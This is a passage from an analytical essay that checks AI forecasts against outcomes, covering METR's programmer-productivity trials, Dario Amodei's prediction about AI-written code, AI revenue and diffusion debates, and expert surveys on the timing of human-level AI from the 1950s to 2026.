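| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
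| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while both groups of experts had expected about 61 or 62. The programmers were fairly good at estimating how long individual tasks would take, but even after working with AI, they misjudged how it had affected their speed.

The machine learning experts' and economists' forecasts differed by only one percentage point, which suggests that technical knowledge of AI did not cause such errors. Both forecasts fell between the results of two earlier experiments, which found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. In the experiment that found a 56% speed-up, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a small exercise that probably resembled many examples in the AI's training data. Experts who relied on results like that were assuming that AI would help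 just as much with a million lines of code written by somebody else.

The AI was less helpful for several reasons. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years, and they lost more time on tasks they already knew well. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against generalising the result. They think AI could substantially speed up work on new or unfamiliar projects, and better AI could also speed up the kind of work they studied.

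METR no longer treats the slowdown as current. In August 2025 it started a second experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first experiment. Both the returning programmers and the new ones were faster with AI on average (last two rows of the table), but both results are also consistent with AI having no effect.

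METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

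Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours unaided. AI shortens nine of them by 5% and the tenth by 90%, saving 13.5% of the total time. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the study, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the one it measured. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

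People report much larger gains when asked. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

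There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, claimed the smallest increases in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could see published work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff finished AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster in January 2026, but the analysis's author thinks their overall productivity rose by much less. Programmers probably work faster with AI now, but nobody has a trustworthy measurement of how much faster.

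### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei's best-known short-term prediction has clearer dates than Hinton's. On March 10, 2025, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He expected that programmers would still decide what to build and whether a design was secure.

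He didn't say whose code he meant. The interpretation most favourable to him is that he meant Anthropic's, in which case AI should have been writing 90% of it by September 2025. A little over seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that the prediction had failed. It estimated, partly from private conversations with employees, that AI was writing about 90% of merged code (code added to the company's shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but nearer 50% across the company. The author acknowledges that the share would be higher if it included single-use scripts.

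Amodei had said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower official figure, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. The actual share could still be 90%, but the company would presumably have published the higher number if it could.

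So it isn't clear that AI had reached the share Amodei expected within six months, even after fourteen months and at the company that makes the tool. But Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and a forecaster who expected it to stay there would have been much further off. Anthropic's figure is self-reported and covers only one company. The available estimates for programmers in general are older. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that by the end of 2024, AI had written about 30% of the new Python functions that American programmers contributed to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

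The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much more people produce. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites the same GitHub research as finding that programmers who adopted AI made only 3.6% more code contributions per quarter. In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into machine code, already write all of the code that computers run. Amodei agreed that the share of code was "a very weak criterion" and said that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

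If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI does 80% of that writing, it frees at most 32% of the working week, enough to produce about 1.5 times as much. Anthropic claims larger gains. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median of 130 research staff estimated in March that they produced four times as much with AI as without it, which the company says is probably somewhat high. Anthropic also describes work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

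### Revenue and public concern

In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median respondent predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. The result was $30.4 billion. The respondents underestimated revenue even though, as a group, they expected rapid AI progress.

Part of the error came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure gives a forecast that is far too low, at $19.2 billion. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but few of those who explained their forecasts seem to have done so.

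Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion, overestimating how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but the result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% in late 2024. Those who gave the highest forecasts expected job losses and concern about safety to attract attention. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents chose a small round number, but it also compares the error to economists' usual complaint that technologists overrate the importance of their technology.

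Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. Epoch AI counts this as having happened. Some respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and others expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report a higher risk. As with the Cybench forecasts, taking a company's incentives into account made the prediction less accurate.

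### Slow diffusion and the replies to it

In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose a general theory of why useful AI arrives later than capable AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" because these technologies transformed society no faster than people and institutions could adapt. They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. The law journal Jotwell illustrates this with legal work: building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting most law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most recent advances count as invention. A forecast based on compute might cover that stage but would leave out the delays in the other two.

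In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor call the rejection of technological determinism one of their core premises. They note that AI companions surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had thought imminent, has not materialised. If they are right, forecasters can be wrong about which effects AI will have, as well as when.

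Amodei gives the best reply in his interview with Patel. He accepts that diffusion takes time, but thinks it is another fast exponential that follows closely behind capability. He says large companies adopt Claude Code many months later than start-ups, because their lawyers must approve it and someone must set it up for everyone, but still much faster than they usually adopt new technology. He also says Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He has an interest in this view, but revenue is harder to exaggerate than productivity.

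Patel doubts that slow diffusion explains much. Companies already pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, although recruiting is difficult and new employees take time to train. He argues that AI would be easier to take on, because a system could read all of a company's messages in minutes and the company could copy one that already worked well. If firms still don't use AI in place of people, he concludes, AI must not yet be able to do the work. His argument fits driverless cars and the programmers in METR's first trial. It fits radiology less well, because insurers require a licensed physician to do the final reading, so a hospital couldn't give that task to AI even if the AI could do it.

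Revenue can grow fast while AI's effects are still small. The $30.4 billion that the three companies were earning is about 0.06% of the wages Patel mentions. Their revenue would reach a tenth of those wages in a little over three years if it kept growing 4.8-fold a year, or in a little over seven if it only doubled each year. Amodei expected Anthropic's growth to slow somewhat in 2026.

Many American workers already use AI, according to a 2026 Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed adults. Among people who perform a given task, the share using AI ranges from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing systems and software. But when AI helped with part of a task, workers reported saving time in only 37% of cases. When it did most or all of the work, which was rare, they reported saving time in 53% of cases. Workers used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, so poor output doesn't seem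 to be the main reason AI often saved no time. These are workers' own impressions, which METR's trial gives reason to treat with caution, and they don't show whether firms produced more. Within those limits, the results suggest that adoption has been faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity implies, but that the benefits have lagged behind adoption.

### Scaling laws or the step to use

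Hinton and Musk both assumed that a partial ability would quickly become a complete and useful one. Hinton expected a profession to disappear because AI had succeeded with images, and Musk thought that cars that could drive themselves some of the time would soon do it reliably. Their mistakes can't have come from the scaling laws for language models, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020.

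Amodei is the only forecaster here who reasons from scaling. In the same talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he described how he came to believe in scaling, and he based his longer-term predictions on "exponential trends". But no scaling law predicts what share of a company's code AI will write, so he had to make that inference and choose the date himself. He later told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, to within a year or two. That is good accuracy over a decade, but the error is longer than the period a three-to-six-month forecast covers.

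Most of the early forecasts therefore went wrong in the step from what AI can do to how people use it and what they gain. This supports premise 3, but it weakens the link to technical expertise, because in METR's trial economists and the programmers themselves made the same kind of mistake as machine learning experts. Forecasts that take this step are also not always too early. The respondents who predicted $16 billion in revenue underestimated how quickly customers would pay for AI, even though their benchmark forecasts were mostly close. Epoch AI thinks they did worse on real-world effects partly because there was less high-quality data to extrapolate from, and suggests collecting more. Critics of extrapolation would presumably agree about the data, but it would be collected in order to extrapolate from a better trend.

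## Forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of their deadlines passed decades ago. In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and thought a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do".

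Marvin Minsky, another founder, was just as hopeful but less specific. He said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The machines they predicted had not arrived when Simon's twenty years ended in 1980, or when Minsky's generation, by any ordinary meaning of the word, ended in the 1990s.

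### How common the early optimism was

People often cite these quotations to show that AI experts have always promised too much. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for Open Philanthropy, went back to the original sources. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate how much there was.

In the same passage as his 1960 prediction, Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and dealing with others face to face. He was wrong about what machines could do, but he did distinguish that from what it would be economical to have them do, which is the distinction that critics accuse experts of missing.

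Minsky may not have made his most famous forecast. In 1970 Life magazine reported that he expected a machine as intelligent as an average person within eight years at most. Minsky denied having said it, and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Other pioneers gave ranges too wide to be useful. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years".

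A survey from 1972 is better evidence of what researchers in general believed. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or close to the field, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Within 20 years was the answer of 27%, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said longer. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so the first two groups, nearly three in five respondents, gave dates that were too early. But only about a quarter of respondents were nearly as optimistic as Simon. The organisers don't seem to have asked how sure respondents were, so their answers can't show whether they were overconfident.

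According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. When excitement returned in the early 1980s, it was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders. The early record therefore shows about fifteen years of optimism among some of the field's leaders, followed by a long period of caution.

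### A single path without a compute trend

The founders' errors support part of premise 1. Some believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Others expected to work out how people think within a few years and then copy it. Each group was confident in a single path, which led them to predict human-level AI much too early.

Simon and Minsky based their predictions on a theory of intelligence rather than a trend in computing power. They made them half a century before anyone fitted a scaling law to a language model, so the failure of those predictions can't show that extrapolating from compute produces early dates. A compute trend would have made them more cautious. A fast computer of the mid-1960s performed roughly a million operations per second, and even the low estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹² operations per second, is a million times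 as much. Closing that gap takes about 20 doublings, or 40 years if computers double in speed every two years, which gives a date of about 2005. The high estimate of 10¹⁸ gives about 2045. A forecaster using this crude method in 1965 would have expected human-level AI at least a quarter of a century later than Simon did.

### Always about twenty years away

The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and taking over the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, and his 1970 forecast was for 24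 years ahead, compared with 20 in 1959.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the cynics' claim that AI has always been about twenty years away. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the 50% date if the predictor gave the year by which such AI was 50% likely. Some cases required judgment, because "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline.

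The most common predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This range accounted for 21 of 62 predictions (34%) by experts and 13 of 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The two groups' full distributions also looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that predictors favor a date about twenty years away because it makes their work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their current careers. They rejected another explanation, that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

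They had reasons to expect experts to do badly. Experts tend to do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Human-level AI is a single event that hasn't happened, so nobody learns from earlier attempts. They also thought progress is easier to predict when it depends on steady work than when it depends on new insights. They criticised predictors who reasoned from Moore's law to AI without first showing that no new insight was necessary. This is an early form of premise 3 and a fair criticism of forecasts that rest on computing power alone.

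The comparison with non-experts shows that the two groups gave similar dates, not that they were equally accurate. Only 15 of the predictions had failed by 2012, and none could yet have proved too late. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions looked much like the others and took this as a sign that recent predictors were making the same mistakes. But if people always say human-level AI is twenty years away, their predictions will look alike even though the early ones fail and later ones come true. A twenty-year prediction made in 2012 gives a date of about 2032, which is still in the future.

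The sample also contains only people who chose to publish a date, so it isn't a cross-section of experts. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Combining all experts could also hide differences between them, since AI Impacts found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Still, if experts and journalists gave similar dates, technical knowledge probably didn't cause the early dates.

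### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys can include experts who would not otherwise publish a forecast, but who chooses to reply can still skew the results. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey, whose first results had appeared in 2014. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

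AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times, with mostly the same questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the latest results. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results only came out in September 2026. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each outcome.

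| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, while VentureBeat gives 2060. The difference is trivial, but any such date depends partly on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve choices. The method of combining matters most when respondents disagree widely, and AI Impacts reports that they do. For example, if five people give 50% dates of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2100 and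 2200, the middle answer is 2040 but the average is 2081.

The respondents also change from one survey to the next. AI Impacts recruited from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. For the latest survey it emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey's forecast is later than a forecast from the whole field would be.

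Respondents also answer a narrower question than critics sometimes assume. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, state their 2023 results on the condition that science continues without disruption. The definitions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) concern what machines could do, not whether anyone adopts them. Respondents are therefore following the instructions when they leave out a war, a ban on AI or reluctant customers. Readers who treat 2042 as the year machines take over the work are misreading the forecast.

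### Every task or every occupation

The full-automation question is about every occupation, while the HLMI question is about every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents put full automation 56 years after HLMI in the latest survey, and over a century after it in 2022.

According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording may explain part of it. The word "task" may make people think of something short and well defined, such as translating a page, while "every occupation" may make them look for the hardest job to automate. Respondents may also think that a job is more than a list of tasks. Neither explanation makes the two dates consistent if people take the definitions literally.

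The gap of 56 years is about three times as large as the total shift in the HLMI date since 2016. Critics can cite the survey's 2042 date as evidence that AI researchers expect rapid progress, while defenders can cite its 2098 date as evidence that they are cautious. Answers also depend on whether the survey gives a probability and asks for the year, or gives a year and asks for the probability. Because the wording can move the date by decades, the date can't be a precise measure of what experts believe. Sarma and colleagues count such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

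### What revisions can reveal

Predictable revisions to a forecast are a sign of bias, even before the outcome is known. If a forecaster expects to be more confident next year that AGI will arrive by 2050, she already has reason to be more confident now. Suppose she gives it a 40% chance and is waiting for a result that is equally likely to raise her forecast to 55% or lower it to 25%. The average is 40%, so her forecast is consistent. If the result were equally likely to move her to 45% or 65%, the average would be 55%, and she should forecast 55% today. An unbiased forecaster may make large revisions, but nobody should be able to predict their direction.

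This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2050. A median date tends to drift slightly later as years pass without AGI. A forecaster who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year always has a median about 20 years away. Every year without AGI moves her median one year later, although she has made no mistake. A small drift towards later dates is therefore not a sign of bias.

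The forecast date for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in December 2024. It became earlier in each new survey, by about 2, 12 and 5 years. If respondents in 2016 had treated HLMI as equally likely every year, eight years without it would have moved their date back to 2069. The shift to earlier dates suggests that earlier respondents underestimated the pace of progress, at least in the opinion of later ones.

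It isn't strong evidence, though. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all three would be towards earlier dates one time in eight. Nearly two-thirds of the total shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and an unbiased group could make a large revision after a big surprise. The further five-year move in 2024 is more suspicious, because a reader who had noticed the pattern could have predicted its direction. But that is only one correct prediction, which could easily happen by chance.

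Other forecasts moved later. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues recontacted people who had answered the 2016 survey. In aggregate, those who replied moved their date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076. Unlike the main surveys, this comparison used answers from the same people. The 14-year shift is more than the three years between surveys can explain, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The date for full automation also moved later between 2016 and 2022, then earlier in the next two surveys.

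Whether forecasts seem to be getting earlier also depends on which survey the comparison starts from. Respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a date within the range that Müller and Bostrom had reported ten years earlier, so someone who compared only these two surveys would see no trend towards earlier dates. But the surveys used different definitions and recruited different people, so the similar dates don't show that experts changed their minds and then changed them back.

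The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved slightly later between August 2025 and July 2026. The question requires a single system to pass a text-only Turing test, a test of ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and to learn to play an old video game. This is a much lower bar than HLMI. A delay of up to 11 months could reflect time passing without such a system, while a longer one would suggest that progress had been slower than forecasters expected. One revision can't show whether the forecasts tend to be too early or too late.

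### Why outcomes count for more

A revised forecast may be less accurate than the one it replaces. Whether the AI Impacts respondents' three revisions between 2016 and 2024 improved their forecast depends on when HLMI arrives. If it arrives in 2035, the revisions reduced the error from 26 years to 7, but if it arrives in 2100, they increased the error from 39 years to 58.

Forecasters can also influence one another. Cotra thought that friends who expected AI soon might have affected her own dates, and researchers who read the same news could all shift their forecasts together without learning anything reliable about AGI. Checking forecasts against outcomes avoids this problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and concluded that most experts had underestimated progress, while AI company leaders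 had been slightly too optimistic. His results are more informative than revised survey dates, but only about the forecasts he could check, none of which was a date in the 2040s.

### Dates that nobody can score yet

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 has the most careful definition of AGI among recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that surpassed nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant would still fail if it did poorly in one other such occupation.

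The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 by this standard. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. The experts therefore expected AGI slightly later than the superforecasters, which is the opposite of what premise 1 implies.

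The panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and reports that leave out this condition make AGI sound closer than the panel thinks it is. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same rough calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065.

None of the 50% dates from Müller and Bostrom, AI Impacts, Metaculus or LEAP has passed, so nobody can say yet whether they are too early or too late. The LEAP date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives by 2100. If it doesn't, that date can't be scored, though the 80% chance the panel gave to AGI arriving by 2100 would count against the panel. Even if AGI arrives sooner, it will be a single event, which can show that a forecaster's date was wrong by 20 years but not whether events she gives a 50% chance happen half the time.

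People may not agree on when to score the forecasts. A Cybernews poll in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled thought such a system already existed, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one.
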